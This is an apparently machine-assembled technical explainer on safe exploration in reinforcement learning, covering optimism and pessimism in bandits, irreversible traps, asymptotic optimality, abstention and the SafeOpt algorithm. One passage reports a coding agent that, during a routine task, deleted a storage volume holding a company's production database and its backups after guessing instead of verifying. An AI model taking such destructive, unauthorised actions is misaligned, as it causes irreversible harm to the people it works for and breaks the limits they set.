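# Exploration for competence versus uncertainty avoidance for safety in learning agents

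## Why does learning pull against staying safe?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from the results of its own actions, without being given a list of correct answers. After each action it receives a number that measures how well the action turned out, and over many rounds it shifts towards actions that bring high numbers. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists games, robotics, autonomous driving and healthcare among the uses of reinforcement learning, and more recently the fine-tuning of large language models.

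Learning of this kind requires exploration, which means taking actions whose value is uncertain. Its counterpart is exploitation, which means taking the action that currently looks best. An agent that only exploits can settle early on a mediocre habit and never find a better one. An agent that explores will eventually do things whose consequences it could not predict, and some of those consequences will be harmful. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone, which cannot crash thousands of times in the real world to learn to fly. Krause (2018) observed in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most earlier work had confined exploration to simulated environments, where a crash does no harm. Research on safe exploration addresses the harder case, in which the agent has to learn in a place where its mistakes can do real damage.

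### States, policies and regret

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. For a model helicopter, the state might be its position, speed and tilt, the action a movement of the controls, and the reward a score for staying close to a planned path. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the helicopter got there. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, and learning is a search for a policy with a high total reward. At the start, the agent does not know the transition probabilities. If it did, it could compute the best policy without flying.

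Much of the theory divides experience into episodes. The agent picks a policy and runs it for a fixed number of steps, then a reset returns it to a starting state, where it can try a revised policy. Resets are trivial in a simulator, but with physical equipment, such as a helicopter, a person has to do them by hand. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes this labour in its formal model. A person can bring the agent back from a state it cannot leave by itself, but each intervention uses up part of a limited budget, and training ends when the budget runs out.

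Regret is the total reward an agent loses while learning, compared with a stated reference policy, usually the best one. If the best policy earns 10 per episode on average, and the agent's first three policies earn 4, 7 and 9, its regret so far is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10. Theorists look for algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, because the average loss per round then shrinks towards zero. A regret of √T, for instance, means an average loss of 0.1 per round after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000.

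Regret depends on what the agent is compared with. A hospital replacing a treatment rule may care less about matching the ideal rule than about doing no worse than the old one. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) therefore measures regret against both the best action and the policy that produced the earlier data. Regret can also hide rare harm, because one crash in ten thousand episodes barely changes the total if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Where safety has a separate limit, such as a maximum temperature, researchers also track constraint violation, which is how far the agent exceeds that limit.

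### Optimism and pessimism

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) separates aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the process itself and which more data cannot reduce, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Uncertainty about the next toss of a fair coin is aleatoric, while uncertainty about whether the coin is fair is epistemic, and a few hundred tosses will greatly reduce it. Confidence bounds quantify epistemic uncertainty by giving a lower and an upper value between which the unknown quantity lies with a stated probability. The bounds get closer together as data arrive.

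The agent still needs a rule for choosing actions while the bounds are far apart. An optimistic agent judges each action by its upper confidence bound, which encourages it to try uncertain actions, while a pessimistic agent uses the lower bound, which discourages it from trying them. The difference is easiest to see in the multi-armed bandit, an MDP with only one state. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Each action is an arm with a fixed average payout that the gambler doesn't know.

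In an example with two arms, the agent has pulled arm A 1,000 times, with an average reward of 0.70, and arm B four times, with an average of 0.90. The uncertainty term is 1/√n, where n is the number of pulls. This is the standard error of the average when single rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The term is about 0.03 for A and 0.50 for B.

| Arm | Pulls | Average | 1/√n | Optimist's score (average + 1/√n) | Pessimist's score (average − 1/√n) |
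|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| B | 4 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.40 | 0.40 |

The optimist pulls B and the pessimist stays with A. They have the same data and the same uncertainty term, but the optimist adds the term and the pessimist subtracts it.

Suppose A's true average reward is 0.70 and B's is only 0.50, so B's four results were lucky. If every further pull of B returned exactly 0.50, the optimist's score for B would fall below its score for A after 27 more pulls. The optimist would then go back to A, having lost 27 × 0.20 = 5.4 units of reward. If B's true average is instead 0.90, the optimist averages 0.20 more per round from now on than it would with A.

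The pessimist pulls A in either case. Its score for A rises towards 0.70, while its score for B stays at 0.40 because only pulling B could change it. If B yields 0.90, the pessimist never learns this and gets 200 fewer units over 1,000 rounds than it would by always pulling B.

So epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data only if the data carry information about what is uncertain. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small prediction problem in which all the training data come from one region and carry no information about a second. Uncertainty about the second region stays the same however large that dataset grows, but a single observation from the second region removes it. Arm B corresponds to the second region for the pessimist.

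Real algorithms use a larger term than 1/√n. The upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB, adds √(2 log(T²/δ)/n), where δ is a small probability of error that the designer accepts. Chen and colleagues trace UCB to work by Lai and Robbins in 1985. With T = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, UCB's term is about six times 1/√n. Its pessimistic counterpart, LCB, subtracts a term of the same form with a slightly different logarithm. Replacing 1/√n with these terms doesn't change the choices in the table.

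Chen and colleagues prove that if an arm's true average is Δ below the best, UCB's optimism leads it to pull that arm on the order of 1/Δ² times, up to a logarithmic factor. For a Δ of 0.20, 1/Δ² is 25, close to the 27 pulls above. UCB's average loss per round tends to zero, and in the worst case no algorithm can do much better.

The better rule also depends on how long the agent will be in use. With a single round left, UCB will still pull the one unexplored arm, even if several well-tested arms give high rewards and no later round remains in which to use what it learns. Sentenac and colleagues find that pessimism works better for short deployments and optimism for long ones. Pessimism is also the natural choice when the agent must learn from a fixed dataset, without any trials. Pessimistic value iteration is designed for this setting and applies the same subtraction to full MDPs.

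### Harm in the world and error in the estimate

In the two-arm example, the worst that could happen to the agent was a low payout. Suppose each pull of B also carries a 2 per cent chance of burning out the whole machine, including arm A. Four pulls would pass without incident 92 per cent of the time (0.98⁴), so the agent's clean record is weak evidence that B is safe. Another 27 pulls would carry a 42 per cent chance of burning out the machine.

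The 2 per cent is a property of the environment. An agent that knew the figure exactly would still face the same danger on every pull, and could only decide whether B was worth it. The belief that B pays 0.90, when it pays 0.50, is an estimation error that more pulls correct. *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) explicitly distinguishes these two kinds of risk. It describes safe exploration as dealing with actions that lead to bad outcomes in the true environment, whereas the paper studies the risk of acting on unreliable estimates, which diminishes as data accumulate.

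Environmental risk is distinct from aleatoric uncertainty. A cliff edge is dangerous even though nothing about it is random, and a coin toss for a penny is random but harmless.

Estimation errors and real dangers need different remedies. Song and colleagues propose an agent that is cautious while data are scarce and grows bolder later, especially towards states and actions it has rarely visited. This makes sense when the only risk is a bad estimate. It helps much less with a danger in the environment, such as a cliff, which stays the same height throughout training. The agent also knows about the cliff only through its estimates, so an estimation error can hide a real danger or create a false one that keeps the agent away from something useful.

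### Mistakes that last

An agent can make up for a low payout later, but not for a burnt-out machine. As Liaw and Plaut (2025) put it in *Learning When Not to Learn*, a self-driving car cannot compensate for a deadly crash by driving more safely later. Optimistic exploration depends on the assumption that later gains can offset early losses, and Liaw and Plaut show where the standard theory includes it. Bandit models usually limit the size of rewards, which limits the average loss from one pull. MDP models usually include resets or allow the agent to get from any state to any other. Under such conditions an agent can try everything and still recover, and most algorithms with formal regret guarantees essentially do try everything, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*.

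The burnout violates these conditions. A bandit cannot model it, because it requires a second state, "broken", that the agent cannot leave. The figure of 5.4 units for a mistaken trial of B no longer holds.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) bases its definition of safety on the agent's ability to return. The usual assumption is ergodicity, which means that every state can be reached from every other under some policy. This assumption fails for most physical systems. A crashed helicopter, for example, cannot recover on its own. Moldovan and Abbeel use a weaker requirement. Someone may recall the agent at a moment it does not control, and a policy is safe at level δ if the agent can then get back to its home state with probability at least δ. Here δ is the required probability of return, not an error probability as in the UCB formula.

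Their examples come from human learners. A novice pilot lifts the helicopter just off the ground and sets it down again, staying low enough that cutting the motor would land it safely. A careful skier avoids a slope that ends in a valley with no lift, because they would be stuck there even if unhurt.

An irreversible change is not always bad. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) contrasts breaking a glass with pouring cream into coffee. Neither can be undone, but most people who pour the cream want it there. The harm depends on whether the agent can make up for the lost reward. For the theory's purposes, a trap is a state with poor outcomes from which the agent cannot return.

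In *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021) similarly reserve "unsafe" for choices that cause irrecoverable loss, such as a broken machine or a threat to life. They say a design that is only impractical violates a feasibility constraint and does no serious harm. They also describe problems that allow a limited number of failures. The limit can be high when a failure is a crashed simulation, but in many problems it is zero.

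Whether an agent's mistake is recoverable depends on its environment as well as its action. Deleted data can be restored if there is a backup, for example. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, relays an account by Jeremy Crane, head of the software company PocketOS. According to Crane, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that held both the company's production database and the backups. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* reports that the agent later wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying". A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence about the cause, but the sequence of events fits an agent acting on a poor estimate in an environment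 where one command could delete both the data and the backups.

An agent that learns only from its own trials has to pull arm B to find out whether doing so burns out the machine. Liaw and Plaut argue that no meaningful regret guarantee is possible in such settings without an additional assumption. Some researchers assume that similar actions have similar outcomes, which lets an agent widen its safe set (the actions or states known from current evidence to meet the safety threshold). Others give the agent a harmless fallback action, or a mentor who shows it what to do when asked. Each approach gives the agent something it did not get from its own exploration. What must an agent know, assume or receive from outside to learn without harm?

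## Can an agent learn what is catastrophic without trying it?

An agent cannot learn what is catastrophic without trying it unless it has outside knowledge, and a small example proves this. An agent has two actions and has tried neither. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 on every later step, the other leads to a state that gives 0, and the agent can never leave either state. Nothing it can observe beforehand distinguishes the two actions. Marcus Hutter described this case in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

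Hutter's proof compares two environments. In one, choosing action 0 first leads to heaven, where the agent earns 1 on every step, and choosing action 1 leaves it with nothing. In the other, the actions are swapped. A policy that always picks the same first action earns nothing in one of the environments, so over T steps its regret there, the shortfall from the best policy, is T. Tossing a fair coin gives an expected regret of T/2 in both environments, and a biased coin does worse in one of them. Every policy therefore loses at least 0.5 per step on average in at least one environment, however long it runs. More computing power would not help, because the agent gets its first informative observation after making the one decision that matters.

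### Making every mistake recoverable

Most regret guarantees for MDPs exclude this problem by assuming either resets or a route from every state to every other. With resets, a catastrophe ruins only one episode. In MDPs with a route between every pair of states, called communicating MDPs, the agent can get back from any bad state. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, contrast these with multichain MDPs, in which the agent can settle permanently into one of several regions, some better than others. They argue that essentially any real system with irrevocable decisions is multichain.

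The guarantees depend on this assumption through the diameter D. For each pair of states, take the average number of steps the quickest policy needs to get from one to the other; D is the largest of these averages. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that an MDP has a finite diameter exactly when it is communicating. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) states that UCRL2, a well-known algorithm that applies optimism to MDPs, has a regret of order DS√(AT) over T steps with S states and A actions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, 10 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 5 give a regret of 100,000 over a million steps, or 0.1 per step.

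A trap makes D infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing. A near-trap is almost as bad. If the agent has only a one-in-a-million chance per step of leaving some state, D is at least a million, and the same formula exceeds T until T reaches about 4 × 10¹⁴. Such an MDP is technically communicating, but no agent will run long enough to benefit from the bound.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for learning without resets, considers an agent whose risk of entering an irreversible state never falls below some ε per step. Its chance of avoiding such a state for t steps is at most (1 − ε)^t. With ε = 0.001, that limit is 37 per cent after 1,000 steps and 0.7 per cent after 5,000. An agent that is allowed to reduce its risk fast enough may never be trapped. If its risk at step t is 1/(t + 1)², for example, it has an even chance of avoiding irreversible states forever.

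An agent that stops exploring may also miss higher rewards, even where nothing is harmful. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes a choice between a safe action that earns 1/2 per step and a second action that may open the way to earning 1 per step. The second action succeeds with an unknown probability ε, which may be zero. No number of failures rules out a tiny positive ε, so an agent must keep trying the second action to perform well for every possible ε. The paper proves that, without prior knowledge, no efficient algorithm can achieve regret that grows only logarithmically with time when ε is zero.

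### Why an asymptotically optimal agent tries everything

One wrong choice between heaven and hell leaves an agent with high regret permanently. Hutter also considered a score that counts that choice as a single wrong decision, which he thought fairer to an agent that had too little information to choose correctly. A related criterion, asymptotic optimality, requires only that the agent eventually act as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that meeting even this weaker criterion puts an agent in danger.

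The setting is much broader than an MDP. The next observation and reward may depend on the agent's whole history, and the environment never resets. The only restriction is that the environment's probabilities must be computable. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value V of a policy is a weighted average of its expected future rewards, with weights that favour the near future. V* is the highest value any policy could achieve from the same history. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap V* − V tends to 0 with probability 1 in every computable environment. For weak asymptotic optimality, only the average of the gap over time has to tend to 0.

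An agent in a trap counts as optimal because the criterion compares it with the best policy from the same history. Suppose an agent could earn 0.8 per step, but at step 10 it falls into a trap where it earns 0.1 per step whatever it does. After 1,000 steps its regret is about 690, but its gap is zero, because the best policy would also earn 0.1 per step from inside the trap. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes software for experimenting with such agents, advises taking the criterion "with a grain of salt" for this reason. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) adds that an agent can reach weak asymptotic optimality by steering into traps, since the best policy inside a trap may be very easy to learn.

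In the theorem, an event is anything that can be true of the agent's complete history, such as "the agent presses the red button at some point" or "the agent gets destroyed". Cohen and colleagues leave the exact meaning of destruction open. It could mean, for example, that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes.

An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation recurs forever and a fixed course of action from that situation would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. Otherwise it becomes inaccessible. The No Heaven assumption is that the agent's value never approaches 1 in the true environment, so no course of action leads permanently to near-maximal rewards.

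The theorem then states that, under No Heaven, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 make every event either happen or become inaccessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either is destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They compare this to mental hospitals, where even a pen gives people the capacity to destroy themselves.

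The proof is by contradiction. A lamp lights up infinitely often, and the agent may press a red button whenever the lamp is on. Suppose the agent presses it only five times. A second environment is identical to the true one until the sixth press, after which it gives the maximum reward for ever. This environment is computable, so the agent's guarantee must hold there too. Because the agent never presses a sixth time, everything it experiences is equally likely in both environments, and its value stays short of 1. But every time the lamp lights up in the second environment, a press would have a value of exactly 1. The gap V* − V therefore never closes, which contradicts the guarantee.

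The argument does not depend on the number five, and induction extends it from a single press to any computable course of action of any fixed length. The agent must therefore try every such course of action infinitely often. If each press destroys it with probability at least ε > 0, its chance of surviving n presses is at most (1 − ε)^n, which tends to 0. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He never tried, and it bothered him that he could never settle the question, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

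The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. They make every event happen unless opportunities for it stop recurring with a positive long-run frequency.

Cohen and colleagues also tested three asymptotically optimal agents on a 10-by-10 grid. Each cell had a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. One agent used Thompson sampling, which draws a possible environment at random from the agent's current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. The other two explored wherever they expected to learn most. All three explored until they fell into traps. The agents planned only six steps ahead with an approximate method, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't strictly test it.

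### How far the theorem reaches

The proof relies heavily on requiring a guarantee in every computable environment, which practical agents do not need. Its second environment gives a reward on the sixth press for no reason. An agent that is allowed to dismiss such possibilities as too unlikely can stop pressing.

A Bayesian agent decides whether to try an action by weighing each possible environment by its probability. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is initially an even chance that it will always give 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 at the first step has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the trial is worthwhile. Suppose the agent instead tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0. The probability that action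 1 will always give 0 is then 102/103, and another trial is worth at most about 0.46, so the agent does better by never trying it again.

If action 1 starts giving reward at step 150, this agent loses half the available reward on every step from then on. It is not asymptotically optimal, so the theorem does not apply to it. Cohen and colleagues note that AIXI, Hutter's idealised Bayesian agent, may stop exploring in the same way, and they consider this reasonable.

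The agent's safety then depends on its prior, the probabilities it starts with. A prior that puts too little weight on traps will lead it into one. In Heaven or Hell, an agent with an even prior picks an action and expects half the reward. Computation is another obstacle. *computational complexity of rl with traps*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that optimal behavior for a given prior is still well defined when there are traps, but that the known efficient algorithms for finding it assume there are none.

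The theorem also puts no limit on how long destruction takes, so an agent it applies to could still have a long and useful working life. Suppose an agent tries a dangerous action only at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with a 1 per cent risk of destruction each time. It will eventually be destroyed with probability 1, but it is more likely than not to survive the first 68 trials, and the 69th comes at step 10⁶⁸.

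Incapacitation is not always a loss. Cohen and colleagues concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it cannot destroy itself. A robot fenced off from a cliff cannot destroy itself by falling, which is what its owner wants. The No Heaven assumption can also fail. A heating controller that gets a reward of 1 whenever the room is warm enough may stay near the maximum reward permanently, and then it has no reason to look for something better.

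Despite these limits, the core result holds. A designer cannot guarantee both that an agent will become optimal in any world and that it will not wreck itself on the way, unless the world is unusually safe. Cohen called the finding "nothing too surprising" in a forum post about the work, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, and concluded that agents should not explore at all but should have a trusted person or system do it for them. The Mentee agent, from the same research, is built on that idea.

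### When an agent may decline to act

Some agents can also choose to do nothing. Liaw and Plaut (AISTATS 2026) ask how much that option helps when no mentor is available. In each round, their agent sees a list of numbers describing its situation. It can then abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit, which means following a policy it learned earlier. The reward for committing is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The agent sees only a noisy version of the reward for what it did, so it learns nothing about the reward for committing when it abstains.

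A delivery drone, for example, can stay on the ground or fly with the controller it was trained with, and x measures how far the wind differs from the wind in training. At x = 0 the situation is familiar, and Liaw and Plaut assume that committing (here, flying) gives a reward greater than 0. They also assume that the reward for committing has a Lipschitz constant L, so it changes by at most L for each unit of distance. If L = 1 and the reward at x = 0 is 1, the reward at a distance of 5 cannot be lower than −4.

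The paper's first theorem shows that caution is necessary. In its setting, inputs are drawn independently from a distribution under which their average distance from the origin is infinite, and committing on an input x earns a reward of 1 − L‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is that input's distance from the origin. Any algorithm that always commits in the first round then has infinite expected regret.

Abstaining would have given a reward of 0, so the loss in the first round alone is at least L‖x‖ − 1, which has an infinite average. For example, let L = 1 and let the distance be 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. The losses are then 1, 3, 7, and so on, and they add 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, and so on to the average, so the expected loss is infinite even though every possible loss is finite. It is still infinite if the agent waits a fixed number of rounds before first committing,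 or commits with a fixed positive probability. The theorem also covers standard bandit algorithms, which start by trying every arm. However, it depends on very heavy tails. If the average distance were finite, the first blind commitment would have a finite expected loss.

The second theorem shows that caution is not always enough. Suppose every input lies at distance T from the origin, where T is also the number of rounds. With T = 100 and L = 1, two reward functions fit everything the agent knows. One equals 1 everywhere, and the other is 1 − ‖x‖, which is 1 at the origin and −99 at distance 100. The agent should commit every time under the first function and never under the second.

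Until the agent first commits, it receives only zeros in both cases, so the probability p that it commits at least once in the 100 rounds is the same in both. In the bad case, one commitment adds 99 to the regret, so the expected regret is at least 99p. In the good case, an agent that never commits misses a reward of 1 in each of the 100 rounds, so the expected regret is at least 100(1 − p). The average of the two bounds is (100 − p)/2, which is at least 49.5, so whatever the agent does, its expected regret is at least 49.5 in at least one of the cases.

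For general T and L, the same average is at least the smaller of (LT − 1)/2 and T/2, so the regret grows in proportion to T. Liaw and Plaut's last step multiplies this bound by the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is zero for an agent that always or never commits. Taking the weighted average directly, as here, avoids this problem, and their conclusion still holds.

The distance has to grow with T for this to work. If the inputs stayed at distance 100 while T rose to a million, a single test flight with a loss of 99 would settle the question and add only about 0.0001 to the average loss per round. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge this limitation. An error in their model is irreparable only for a given number of rounds, whereas a trap in an MDP stays a trap however long the agent runs.

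### A cautious algorithm

Learning is possible in a case between these two results, where inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm for this case takes a ball of radius ln T around the origin and divides it into cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)). For T = 500,000 rounds and a single input number (n = 1), the radius is about 13 and the cubes are roughly 2,100 short intervals.

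The agent always abstains outside the ball. Inside, it keeps the average reward of its past commitments in each cube and adds two margins, one for noise and one for how much the reward can vary within the cube. If the total is below 0, the cube is almost certainly bad, and the agent never commits there again. Otherwise it commits and updates the average. The agent needs fewer commitments to rule out worse cubes.

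The algorithm is optimistic inside the ball and pessimistic outside it. The Lipschitz assumption limits the harm from this optimism, because no reward inside the ball can be much below −L ln T. With L = 1 and 500,000 rounds, a single mistake can lose at most about 13. So the agent still learns which situations are bad by trying them, and the guarantee only keeps each mistake small compared with T. If a loss of 13 means a wrecked drone, the guarantee is too weak, and the designer would need a smaller ball.

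The expected regret is of order

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T),

where σ² describes the noise. The first part is the cost of learning inside the ball. It grows more slowly than T, but only just when the input has many dimensions: the exponent is 2/3 for one dimension and 11/12 for ten. The second part is the price of always abstaining outside. It is negligible for a Gaussian distribution, whose tails are thin. For a Cauchy distribution, which has an infinite average distance, about 5 per cent of inputs fall outside a radius of 13, or some 24,000 of 500,000 rounds. That share shrinks as T grows, so the average loss still tends to 0, even though the first theorem gives a reckless algorithm infinite expected regret on the same inputs. If all the inputs lie at distance T, the second part equals T, as the second theorem requires.

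Liaw and Plaut ran simulations with one-dimensional inputs, with ten runs of up to 500,000 rounds for each setting. They compared the cautious algorithm with Lipschitz UCB1, a standard optimistic algorithm that also divides the inputs into cells, and with two fixed rules.

| Reward for committing | Inputs | Always commit | Always abstain | Lipschitz UCB1 | Cautious algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
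| 1 | Gaussian | No regret | Highest regret | Low regret | Low regret |
| 1 | Cauchy | No regret | Highest regret | Low regret | Low regret |
| 1 − \|x\| | Gaussian | Very high regret | Grows with T | Low regret | Low regret |
| 1 − \|x\| | Cauchy | Very high regret | Grows with T | Very high regret | Low regret |

The two learning algorithms differ only in the last row, where committing on distant inputs is disastrous and such inputs do occur. With Gaussian inputs, distant ones are so rare that the standard algorithm avoids disaster even though it would commit on them.

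The simulations are more encouraging than the theorem at this scale. Without constants, the first part of the bound is about 1.1 million for T = 500,000 in one dimension, more than twice what an agent could lose by never committing. It drops below T only after about 25 million rounds. But the simulations used synthetic inputs, and Liaw and Plaut found no other risk-sensitive algorithm that allowed a fair comparison. Their algorithm also has to be given L and the noise level, and setting L too low would make the ball look safer than it is.

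### Four ways out

Heaven or Hell has no solution as stated, so every positive result on safe learning depends on changing the problem. There are four kinds of changes, and many algorithms combine them.

The most common assumption is that the agent can recover from its mistakes. If it can leave hell, it can try both actions and lose only a few steps. Resets and communicating MDPs both make this possible. Plaut and colleagues also include asymptotic optimality in this category, along with versions of regret that judge the agent only on the states it actually reaches. Under these definitions, an agent can still score well after a mistake it can't undo. For example, a self-driving car that has crashed is evaluated only on how well it acts given that it has crashed.

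Prior knowledge can take the form of a complete list of forbidden actions, a policy known to be safe, or a harmless fallback such as abstaining. Partial knowledge may not be enough. Yu and Heidt's algorithm for multichain MDPs starts with the transition graph, which shows what states can follow each action but not how likely they are. It uses this graph to find the regions within which the agent can move freely and always return. In Heaven or Hell, the graph would show that both actions are final, but not which one is good. Yu and Heidt's agent can learn that from a simulator or from several separate runs, one of which may have to end in hell.

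Outside help means that someone who already knows the right action shows it to the agent. The agent then has to recognise when it needs to ask, so Plaut and colleagues combine a mentor with the assumption that advice for one state carries over to similar ones.

Smoothness lets an agent use the result of one action as evidence about another. This requires a measure of similarity between the actions and a starting point known to be good, such as the origin in Liaw and Plaut's model. From there, the agent can draw conclusions about nearby actions before trying them, but these conclusions weaken with distance. In the example with T = 100, the agent could conclude from smoothness only that the reward was between −99 and 1.

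## How can an agent widen the region it knows to be safe?

An agent can widen its safe set by measuring at a point it already knows to be safe, using smoothness to certify nearby points as safe, and then measuring at those. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm of this kind. One of the paper's test cases is electrical stimulation of an injured spinal cord. Electrodes can deliver many patterns of stimulation, some of which help recovery while others cause pain, so it is sensible to next try a pattern similar to one that has worked well.

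SafeOpt treats this as a bandit problem. The agent chooses from a finite set D of options, and an unknown function f measures both the reward and the safety of each option. Each time the agent tries an option x, it observes f(x) plus random noise. It looks for the option with the highest f, but every option it tries must satisfy f(x) ≥ h, where h is the safety threshold.

### Bounds from a Gaussian process

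The designer must supply a seed set S₀ of options known to be safe, a Lipschitz constant L for f, and a Gaussian process that models f. For every option, tried or untried, the Gaussian process gives an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) that measures epistemic uncertainty. The designer also chooses the Gaussian process's kernel, a function that determines how strongly a measurement at one option changes the estimate at another. With a typical kernel, σ is small near the options the agent has measured and large far from them.

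In round t, the confidence interval for f(x) is

μₜ₋₁(x) ± √βₜ · σₜ₋₁(x).

A larger βₜ makes the interval more likely to contain the true value but slows the agent down. SafeOpt keeps only the part of each new interval that overlaps with all the earlier ones for the same option, so the bounds never loosen. The resulting interval has lower bound lₜ(x), upper bound uₜ(x), and width wₜ(x) = uₜ(x) − lₜ(x).

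### One round of SafeOpt

Each round starts with certification. Between a safe option x and another option x′, f can fall by at most L times the distance d(x, x′). The agent therefore adds x′ to its safe set if

lₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

for at least one x that is already in the set.

The agent then looks for safe options that are worth measuring. An option x is an expander if measuring it might enlarge the safe set, which means that

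uₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

for at least one x′ outside the set. If f(x) turned out to be as high as its upper bound, the agent could certify x′. An option is a possible maximiser if its upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set, because it might then be the best safe option.

Among the expanders and possible maximisers, the agent picks the option with the widest interval, measures f there, updates the Gaussian process and starts the next round. It can stop when none of these intervals is wider than a chosen accuracy ε.

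SafeOpt thus uses pessimistic estimates (the lower bounds) to determine what the agent may try and optimistic estimates (the upper bounds) to determine which of those options are worth trying.

The expanders are necessary because an agent may have to try mediocre options before it can certify a better one as safe. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with SAFE-UCB, a simpler rule that always tries the certified option with the highest upper bound, on 100 random functions over a 50-by-50 grid. SAFE-UCB sometimes neglected options at the edge of the safe set whose values were just above the threshold, and then got stuck at a local optimum. Its average regret was higher than SafeOpt's.

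### An example on a line

Suppose the options are closely spaced points on a line from x = 0 to x = 6, with h = 0, L = 1 and a seed at x = 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the agent's estimates are exactly right, but it must still allow for an error of 0.2 because its measurements are noisy.

| Agent measures at | f(x) | Lower bound | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | x = 1.0 |
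| x = 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | x = 1.8 |
| x = 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | x = 2.1 |
| x = 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | x = 2.1 |

The lower bound of 1.0 at x = 0 certifies every point up to x = 1.0, because f can fall by at most 1 over that distance. The agent then measures at x = 1.0, gets a lower bound of 0.8, and can certify points up to x = 1.8. After two more measurements, it stops at x = 2.1.

Noise shortens every step. With exact measurements, the first step would have reached x = 1.2. If f keeps falling at the same rate after x = 2.1, it reaches 0 at x = 2.3, and an agent with exact measurements would reach that point.

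The agent can reduce its margin by measuring repeatedly, but halving the margin takes four times as many measurements. If a single measurement has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the margin is two standard errors, a margin of 0.2 takes 25 measurements, 0.1 takes 100, and 0.05 takes 400. With a margin of 0.1, the agent could reach x = 2.2.

A long stretch of barely safe points can also slow or stop the agent. If f were 0.1 along a stretch of length 1, an agent with a margin of 0.2 could not cross it. An agent with a margin of 0.05 could cross only in steps of 0.05, so it would need 20 steps and 8,000 measurements. An agent using a Gaussian process would need fewer measurements, because each one also gives information about neighbouring points.

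Suppose that f is negative between x = 2.3 and x = 3.0, with a low point of −0.35 at x = 2.65, and then climbs to 3 at x = 6. The best option is at x = 6, but the agent will never reach it. Since L = 1 and f(2.65) = −0.35, f(x) is at most −0.35 + (2.65 − x) = 2.3 − x for any x to the left of the gap. Even with an exact measurement at x, the agent can't certify any point beyond x + (2.3 − x) = 2.3 as safe.

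The same calculation works for any unsafe gap on a line, however narrow. In two or more dimensions, the agent may be able to go around an unsafe region, unless the region surrounds the agent. If it can't go around, it needs more than smoothness and its original seed, such as a second seed on the far side. *GoSafe* (2021), an extension of SafeOpt for robots, aims to find the global optimum.

### What SafeOpt guarantees

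Because of such gaps, Sui and colleagues compare SafeOpt only with the best option that is safely reachable. If the agent knows f to within ε everywhere in a set S, smoothness allows it to extend S to

R_ε(S) = S ∪ {x′ ∈ D : f(x) − ε − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x ∈ S}.

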